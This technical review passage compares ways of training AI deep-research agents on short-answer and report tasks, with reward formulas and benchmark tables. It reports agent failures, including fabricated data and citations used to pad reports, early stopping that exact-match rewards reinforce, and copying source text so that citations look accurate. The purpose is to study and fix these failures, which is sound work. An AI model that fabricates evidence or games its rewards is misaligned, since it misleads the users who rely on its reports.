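Models with similar scores on short-answer questions can score very differently on reports. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's technical report on its model, gives results on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of 101 research tasks with 20 to 43 expert-written criteria each. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 50.1, the lowest of nine models, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.6. Their published scores on BrowseComp, a short-answer benchmark, are close (59.2 for Gemini and 57.8 for Claude, both with software that manages the context). StepFun suggests that Gemini relied on what it already knew in the research tasks instead of searching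 extensively.

StepFun's explanation is plausible, but the report doesn't give the number of searches each model made, and StepFun was comparing a rival's model with its own, which scored 65.3. The software around the model may matter too. Google's deep research product scored 63.7 on the same benchmark.

Persistence on short-answer questions seems to be teachable. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with MiroThinker-30B, an open model trained for long searches. The table gives the number of attempts, out of about 100 on each benchmark, in which the judge found that the agent had stopped too early.

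| Benchmark | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4 | 20 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 1 | 38 |
| GAIA | 12 | 41 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 1 | 75 |

On xbench-DeepSearch, at least 16 of GPT-5-mini's 75 early stops still led to correct answers, and an exact-match reward would have reinforced them. The model answered 41 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 attempts free of errors, so at least 22 correct attempts contained an error. Only six attempts had an error other than stopping early, so at least 16 of those correct attempts stopped early.

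Despite MiroThinker's persistence, an earlier version of the agent came second to last for overall report quality in the OPPO study, just ahead of Tongyi. Both use much smaller models than the leading commercial products do, and size may explain more of the gap than training does.

### Sources that disagree

The TREC-Biogen figures work out to about seven relevant passages per required fact. Seven papers on whether a vaccine works against a new variant will rarely agree completely, so a report has to explain which results are more credible and why.

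Short-answer training develops part of this skill. If a blog post wrongly says that Marten Voss was a botanist, an agent that trusts it may reject the right museum. Learning to distrust such pages therefore raises the reward, but telling the reader about the conflict does not.

Yu and colleagues found that 10 of Open Deep Research's reports and 23 of Step-DeepResearch's ignored contradictions or relied too heavily on one source. They warn that in Step-DeepResearch this failure combines with unsupported claims, but their counts don't show a link there. Of the 23 reports, 18 (78%) also made unsupported claims, about the same as the 80% for all of the system's reports. There is a link in Open Deep Research, where nine of the ten reports made unsupported claims, compared with a quarter overall, but ten reports is a very small sample.

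These counts probably understate the problem. A judge can notice an ignored contradiction only if the agent retrieved both sides, and an agent that stops after the first plausible source retrieves only one.

### Conclusions and structure

A short-answer question only requires the agent to conclude that a single candidate meets all the conditions. Reports also need conclusions that go beyond any one source. For example, an agent might find that most surviving maritime museums have both volunteers and town funding. It would then have to consider whether either explains their survival, perhaps by looking for museums that had both and still closed.

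The OPPO team attributes 11.1% of failures to shallow analysis and 4.3% to a lack of rigour. The most common failure, at 19.0%, is fabricated content, which includes technical terms, methods and references that look professional but have no support.

*Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research tasks that combine text and images, tests 25 systems on steps that build on one another. The failure rate rises from 48.8% in the first third of the steps to 69.3% in the last third. Some of that increase is inevitable, since a step that depends on a failed one will usually fail too. The most common failure among deep research systems is what the paper calls "knowledge override", in which the model relies on its prior knowledge instead of the evidence. *Mr.LHDR* concludes that access to search tools isn't enough to keep conclusions grounded in evidence.

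Organization causes far fewer problems. Poor structure and repetitive padding together make up only 4.8% of the failures in the OPPO study. This suggests that agents' reports usually fail for other reasons, but it doesn't prove that the other reports were well organized, because a judge looking for serious errors may overlook a dull structure.

### Admitting ignorance

Sometimes the honest answer is that the agent couldn't find out. An exact-match reward never favours saying so, because a wrong guess costs nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$ and an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average, which is positive only if

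$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, an agent should guess only if it is more likely right than wrong. With $c = 3$, it should be at least 75% sure.

GRPO complicates the choice of $c$ because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four guess and four abstain, each guess is right 20% of the time, and $c = 0.1$. Guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining, since 0.2 is well above the threshold of 0.09. But in 41% of such groups, all four guesses are wrong. Each abstention then gets an advantage of 1 and each guess gets −1, even if $c$ is only 0.001. Averaged over all possible groups, an abstention gets about 0.21 and a guess −0.21, so training pushes the agent to abstain when it should guess. Tongyi's version of GRPO avoids this distortion because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

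A report might contain 40 factual claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 40 are right is about 1.5%, and on average four are wrong. The report needs to mark the doubtful claims, because a reader can't cope with those errors if all 40 claims are stated with the same confidence.

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes the calibration of uncertainty among the ways a report can succeed or fail. A well-calibrated agent is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. An exact-match reward can't teach calibration, because the agent gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it claims to be 10% or 99% sure.

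According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun scores search tasks on whether the answer matches the right entity, and scores reports against a rubric. A third reward, for general tasks without a checkable answer, drops to zero if a response makes overconfident claims or fabricates citations. The description of the search reward includes no such penalty.

### Is search the scarcer skill?

None of this matters much if the base model can already do what the exact-match reward leaves out. Language models learn from enormous amounts of organized prose before search training, and later training on human preferences teaches them to write clear answers. If poor searching is what limits their reports, training on search alone is a sensible use of a limited budget.

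The OPPO study supports this argument. It found that organizational failures were rare, which suggests that the base model already knows how to organize a report. It also found that fabrication and shallow analysis tend to occur when the agent has gathered too little information. If agents fabricate mainly to fill gaps in their evidence, better searching should reduce fabrication without any training in honesty.

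An agent that can search well may not search for the evidence its report is missing. Step-DeepResearch's model, Step 3.5 Flash, scored 69.0 on BrowseComp with context management, so it can search well. But Yu and colleagues found unsupported claims in 80 of its 100 reports, and suggest that it invents data to fill out a report's structure when the evidence runs short.

Failure counts for individual agents suggest that their weak point may be neither finding pages nor writing. The OPPO team converts the number of failures $E$ in each broad category into a score, $100\cos(\pi E/200)$. Solving for $E$ from the published scores gives the counts per 100 reports in the table. The "reasoning" column covers understanding the request, planning, and the depth and scope of the analysis.

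| Agent | Reasoning | Retrieval | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| OpenAI's o3 deep research | 47 | 74 | 71 |
| MiroThinker | 66 | 83 | 90 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80 | 80 | 69 |

Tongyi is close to OpenAI's agent on retrieval and writing, but has far more reasoning failures. One possible explanation is that short-answer questions specify exactly what to look for, so they give an agent little practice at deciding what to investigate and how deeply. A simpler explanation is that Tongyi's 30B model is weaker at reasoning. Comparing Tongyi's failures with those of its base model would help distinguish between these explanations.

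A more direct test would remove searching from the task. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports such a test for questions with known answers, where models receive every relevant Wikipedia article with the question. Nine models scored between 75.1 and 87.3, so they got 13% to 25% of the questions wrong even with perfect retrieval.

One could do the same for reports by giving an agent all 50 relevant passages for a TREC-Biogen request. If its report then covered nearly all the required facts and explained the disagreements, the agent would be weaker at search than at writing reports, and short-answer training would address the right problem. If the report still left out required facts that were in the passages, more practice on short-answer search questions would be unlikely to help.

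## Combining short-answer training with training on reports

Short-answer training improves searching far more than it improves reports. A builder who wants good reports as well has to either leave the search agent as it is and have a second model write the report from its findings, or train one model on both tasks, together or one after the other.

### A separate writer

*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) divides the work between two models that both start from Qwen3-4B. The searcher is trained with reinforcement learning on about 5,000 short-answer questions. The writer is trained with supervised fine-tuning to plan a report and then write it, with citations, from the searcher's trajectory.

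With this split, the searcher can still train on questions with known answers, the writer needs no search tools during training, and the builder can switch to a better writer later without retraining the searcher. Singh and colleagues claim the best results among open-weight systems at the time on short-answer tests and on DeepResearch Bench.

The drawback is that the report's quality doesn't affect the searcher's reward. Yu and colleagues represent a report as $r = f_\theta(q, D)$, where $q$ is the request and $D$ is the evidence collected for it. A better writer improves $f_\theta$, but $D$ stays the same. If the request is about how small maritime museums survived, a searcher trained to identify one museum might pass on thorough notes about Skelhaven and almost nothing about anywhere else. If a good report needs seven facts and the notes contain four, even an excellent writer can cover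 only those four, unless it remembers or invents the rest.

Singh and colleagues do adjust the searcher's behavior. They argue that rewarding only correct answers eventually leads an agent to repeat identical tool calls. They therefore have a judge model, GPT-4.1, label each search as new or redundant, and the labels affect the reward. This lets the builder encourage broader searching, but a new search may still contribute nothing to the report.

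Another way to improve the notes is to reward them directly. *O²-Searcher* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3B model on short-answer and open-ended questions in the same run. Short answers receive an exact-match reward. For an open-ended question, the model produces a list of key findings, which a separate writer could expand into a report.

The reward for a list gives a weight of 0.4 to correct formatting without repetition, 0.4 to varied search queries, and 0.2 to agreement with a reference list. To measure agreement, a program pairs findings that are close in meaning, using each finding only once. Suppose the model lists six findings about maritime museums, the reference has eight, and three pairs match. Precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/8, so the F1 score, which combines them, is 0.43. That adds only 0.09 to the reward, while format and variety together can add up to 0.8.

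The facts get little weight, but the model did worse when agreement was the only reward for lists. The table gives the results of training with each version, in percent.

| Reward for lists | Agreement with reference findings | Short answers, familiar question sets | Short answers, other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 17.1 | 40.7 | 37.1 |
| Agreement and format | 22.9 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
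| Agreement, format and varied queries | 25.2 | 43.4 | 39.3 |

A small model probably matches so few reference findings at first that agreement alone gives it little to learn from. Short answers also improved, although the reward for them was the same in all three runs. This suggests that some habits learned from open-ended questions also help with short-answer ones.

The agreement scores come from only 60 test questions. The reference findings come from an automated agent's searches, so the scores penalize the model for correct findings that the agent missed. The model could search for at most four rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same rewards would work for long searches.

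### Both tasks in one run

Databricks trained the final version of KARL on BrowseComp-style questions and requests for biomedical reports together. The table compares it with the better of the two specialists, each trained on only one of these tasks. Gains are relative to the untrained base model.

| Test | KARL's score | KARL's gain | Better specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 58.5 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
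| TREC-Biogen (reports) | 80.2 | 14.2 | 19.0 |
| FinanceBench | 76.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| FreshStack | 55.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| PMBench | 35.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| QAMPARI | 47.8 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

KARL is the only one of the three models that beats the base model on all six tests, though it is not the best of the three on any of them. It gets 93% of the short-answer specialist's gain on BrowseComp-Plus and 75% of the report specialist's gain on reports. The shortfall on reports may be partly due to shorter training, since KARL had two rounds and the report specialist had three.

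*KARL* claims in its abstract that models trained on varied search tasks generalize "substantially better" than models trained for one benchmark. Results from single attempts don't support such a strong claim. On the four tests that none of the agents trained for, KARL averages 53.7 and the report specialist 53.3. KARL is well ahead on FinanceBench and behind on the other three.

Mixing the two tasks takes some care because short-answer questions take many more steps than reports. In Databricks's first round, the median attempt took 50 steps for a short-answer question and 4 for a report. At those lengths, a mix with equal numbers of each would draw about 93% of its steps from short-answer questions. Databricks therefore balanced the number of training tokens instead, using 6,270 report requests and 1,218 short-answer questions in the first round, then 11,371 and 1,336 in the second.

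The second ratio is surprising because it has relatively more report requests, even though the median attempts were by then closer in length (20 steps and 6), which should have called for fewer. But medians are only a rough guide to total tokens, so the balance may still have been about right. Mei and colleagues used four short-answer questions for every open-ended one, the opposite of KARL's emphasis. But their short-answer questions were easy, and the open-ended ones generally took more searches, so both projects used more of the task with shorter attempts.

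Differences in reward also need balancing. Suppose four of eight reports score 0.75 and four score 0.65. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 1 and −1, just as they would be for four correct and four wrong short answers. KARL's method doesn't divide. For an attempt $y$ at question $x$ with reward $r$, it adjusts the model $\pi$ to bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

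$$\beta_2 \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r - \hat V(x), \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta_1 \ln\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r_i/\beta_1}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that made the $G$ saved attempts, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are settings. When $\beta_1$ is large, $\hat V$ is close to the group's average reward. The right side is then about $\pm 0.5$ for the short answers but only $\pm 0.05$ for the reports, so a small difference between two reports changes the model little. This makes sense if the judge model can't measure small differences reliably. To train on both tasks, Databricks adds their losses.

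Reports also needed a different pass-rate filter, since a report is rarely simply right or wrong. Databricks counted a report as a success if it scored at least 0.6 in the first round, and raised the threshold to 0.7 in the second.

### Imitating the two specialists

Fine-tuning the base model on both specialists' attempts is simpler than a joint run because each specialist can train separately, with settings that suit its task. The resulting model did about as well as KARL on the training tasks, but combining several attempts improved its results only on those tasks.

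The imitator's published average on unfamiliar tests, 59.4 with one attempt per question, probably leaves out PMBench, because it is close to KARL's average of 59.7 on the other three tests. It is therefore probably not comparable to KARL's average of 53.7, which includes PMBench.

When KARL makes ten attempts and writes one final answer based on all of them, its average on those three tests rises to 67.6, while the imitator's average barely changes with extra attempts. *KARL* plausibly interprets this as evidence that reinforcement learning teaches more general search skills.

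Extra attempts at run time can also make up for performance lost to joint training. With ten attempts, KARL scores 86.7 on reports, slightly above the specialist's 85.0 with one attempt. A builder who can run that many attempts may not need a specialist.

### Short answers first, reports second

Shao and colleagues fine-tune DR Tulu on a mixture of short and long answers, then run reinforcement learning on about 9,000 requests for long answers. Short-answer questions thus give the agent some early practice at searching but don't affect the later rewards.

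The reward comes mainly from rubrics that change during training. About 4,000 of the requests come from a dataset that supplies its own rubrics. For each of the others, a program searches the web before training and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes the initial criteria. For the request about maritime museums, the program might find an article on museum funding, and GPT-4.1 might then write a criterion that requires figures on ticket sales and town subsidies. These initial criteria stay in use throughout training.

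At each training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the agent's latest attempts at the request and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful material that the existing rubric doesn't cover. For example, if the agent discovers in one attempt that several museums survived by renting out their quays, a new criterion can reward that finding. Negative criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying whole passages from sources to make the citations look accurate.

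A judge model scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $J_k$ is the score for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, which is negative for a bad habit. Suppose a report fully meets a criterion with weight 3, half meets one with weight 2, and has a bad habit with weight −1. It scores $(3 + 1 - 1)/5 = 0.6$.

The program then removes any added criterion that gives every attempt the same score, since such a criterion can't distinguish between attempts. It ranks the others by how widely their scores vary and keeps only the top few. This limits the amount of grading, but it can also remove an important criterion because every attempt fails it. For instance, if no attempt mentions museums that closed, the program would remove a criterion that requires mentioning them.

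The table shows how DR Tulu's report scores changed during reinforcement learning.

| Stage | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| After 1,000 steps | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 |
| Finished agent | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |

Most of the gain on ScholarQA-CS2, where half of the score seems to depend on citations, came in the first 1,000 steps. Most of the gains on the other three benchmarks came later. A builder who stopped early would have concluded that rubric training mainly improves citations.

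The final reinforcement learning run, however, took 27,000 GPU hours, or about 70 days on the 16 GPUs that Shao and colleagues normally used. Fine-tuning took 136 GPU hours and raised the average score by 22.0 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 11.7. Even training on just 5% of the fine-tuning examples gave better results than skipping fine-tuning.

Searching before writing the rubrics seems to help a little. In 500-step runs with fixed rubrics, the average score rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on search results, to 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and to 54.8 with one general prompt for all requests. But in all three runs, scores rose on ScholarQA-CS2 and changed little or fell on the other benchmarks, possibly because the runs used only requests about scientific literature.

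Updating the rubrics raises scores by up to two points over fixed ones, and the advantage grows with longer training. The method doesn't depend on a strong judge. The average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3 with Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, as both judge and rubric writer, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. Turning off the separate citation reward made little difference.

### One scoring format for everything

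*QUEST* scores every task with a tree of criteria, which is very small for a short-answer question. The leaves are single checks, the branches group them, and the root gives the total. A request for three museums in former customs houses might have one branch per museum, with leaves for the building, the opening year and a supporting web page. If the branches count equally and two of the museums pass, the response scores 0.67. Some leaves are critical, so a response gets no credit for a museum that was never a customs house, even if its other checks pass.

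For tasks with checkable requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 collects facts from the web, builds the tree and then writes the question. GPT-5 turns the tree into a program that grades responses. The finished set has 5,934 such tasks and 2,227 requests for reports. Most are for fine-tuning, and only 864 checkable tasks and 269 report requests are for reinforcement learning. Tongyi DeepResearch, which provided the example trajectories, never completed any of those 864 tasks successfully.

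To grade a report, the judge model compares it with a reference report by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scores both on every criterion, and the agent's share of the combined score determines its rubric reward $s$. A report that scores at least as high as the reference has a share of at least 0.5 and earns 1. Each step down of 0.025 in the share lowers the reward by 0.25, and a share below 0.425 earns 0.

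A second model checks the citations. If $f$ is the share of them that their pages support, the final reward is

$$R = 0.75s + 0.25fs$$

Suppose the agent's report on maritime museums scores 0.72 and the reference scores 0.78. The agent's share is $0.72/1.50 = 0.48$, so $s = 0.75$. If 16 of its 20 citations hold up, $f = 0.8$ and

$$R = 0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.7125$$

Without citations, the same report would score 0.5625. Because $f$ is multiplied by $s$, good citations can't make up for failing the rubric, much as a wrong answer gets nothing under Zhang and colleagues' evidence reward.

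However, $f$ doesn't penalize a report for citing few sources, although the rubric may. A report with one supported citation gets the same $f$ as one with forty, so adding a doubtful citation can only lower the reward. Citations that the checker can't settle, for example because the page won't load, don't count either way.

### Scoring schemes that failed

QUEST adopted this comparison after two simpler schemes failed. In the first, the judge marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or fully met, without seeing a reference report. About half of all responses scored close to 1, so good and poor reports got similar scores.

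They then had the judge decide only whether the agent's report won, tied or lost against a stronger model's. Early in training, almost every report lost, which gave GRPO as little to learn from as giving every report full marks.

DR Tulu also marks each criterion on a three-step scale without a reference report, yet its reward worked, probably because it adds criteria based on the agent's own attempts and discards criteria that no longer distinguish between those attempts. QUEST solves the same problem with a fixed reference report and finer scores. QUEST also tried DPO on pairs of better and worse reports. DPO had given OffSeeker small gains on short answers, but in QUEST training was unstable and the reports didn't improve. QUEST suggests that reports differ in too many ways for such pairs to be reliable.

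The final scheme still leaves some doubt about how responses of similar quality are ranked. The judge during training was Qwen3-4B, a small model. QUEST compared it with a larger model by having both rank the same three responses to each of 45 requests. The two judges gave identical rankings for 28 requests and disagreed on about 16% of all pairs of responses. Random errors would matter less over many attempts, but a consistent preference for, say, longer reports would affect training.

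### What each stage contributed to QUEST

QUEST-35B started from a newer Qwen model. According to *QUEST*, fine-tuning alone raised scores on most benchmarks with checkable answers but lowered report scores. Reinforcement learning then raised report scores substantially but slightly lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. An extra stage before fine-tuning, which taught the model to summarize its history and extract facts from web pages, helped overall.

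Fine-tuning lowered report scores, which is surprising because GPT-5.2 had polished the example reports. DR Tulu's fine-tuning raised report scores, but it started from an older and much smaller model. A model that already writes well may get worse by imitating reports based on another agent's searches, even if those reports are polished.

The polishing also means that QUEST's writing doesn't come only from its rewards, so a builder who used the same tree of criteria without these examples might get different results.

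### Other sources of criteria

Other projects from 2026 seek better criteria from different sources. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses evidence trees to tie criteria to facts instead of a judge's general impressions. Lv and colleagues use expert preferences, which should capture qualities that people notice but rarely write down.

Commercial developers such as OpenAI and StepFun also combine the two kinds of task, but score each kind differently. Separate rewards are easier to build than QUEST's single format, but the builder must then decide how much each kind of task should count.

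### The cost of grading

A judge model can check within seconds whether an answer matches a short reference answer such as "1926". QUEST's trees took about four minutes on average to grade a response, and up to 30 minutes in the slowest cases. At that average, a training step with 64 requests and eight attempts at each would need about 34 hours of grading if the responses were graded one at a time. Grading the same number of short answers at two seconds each would take 17 minutes.

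QUEST grades many responses at once and continues training while slow evaluations finish. Late scores count towards a later step, so the model learns partly from attempts that a slightly older version made. This reduces the waiting time but not the number of calls to the judge. DR Tulu also requires additional calls to GPT-4.1, which writes new criteria at every step.

Creating the tasks also takes work. QUEST kept 35% of the 17,000 checkable tasks it generated and 74% of 3,000 report requests. A checkable task can have more than 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of grading code, and a person needs over an hour to inspect one that large. In a sample of 100 tasks from the fine-tuning data, 97 had grading code that matched the task.

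### Choosing by intended use

The right combination depends on what users will ask for and on where the current agent falls short.

1. If users mostly want names, dates and figures, short-answer training is enough. A reward for evidence is worth adding if they need to check the sources. Training on reports would add a large grading bill and might slightly reduce accuracy on hard searches.

2. If users want reports, the builder should first give the current agent's notes on a few dozen real requests to a strong writing model. If the notes contain what the reports need, a separate writer is the cheapest solution. If important facts are missing, the searcher needs a reward for finding them.

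3. If users want both short answers and reports from a fixed collection, such as a company's documents, KARL's joint run is a good model. The builder can list the facts that each answer should contain and balance the two tasks by tokens.

4. If most requests are open-ended and the agent searches the live web, DR Tulu's order makes more sense, with short answers in fine-tuning and reports in reinforcement learning. A small model will probably need the long examples. A strong one should be tested after fine-tuning, because QUEST's reports got worse at that stage.

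5. If requests combine exact requirements with prose, such as a comparison of ten museums with a source for every figure, a tree of criteria can give credit for each part. The builder should expect slow grading and should test the scoring scheme on ordinary reports before training, to see whether it gives nearly all of them the same score.

Anyone who trains an agent on reports also needs a separate set of real requests, and people or a different judge model to grade the agent's reports on them. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't necessarily mean better benchmark scores, so builders can't use the training reward alone to decide when to stop.
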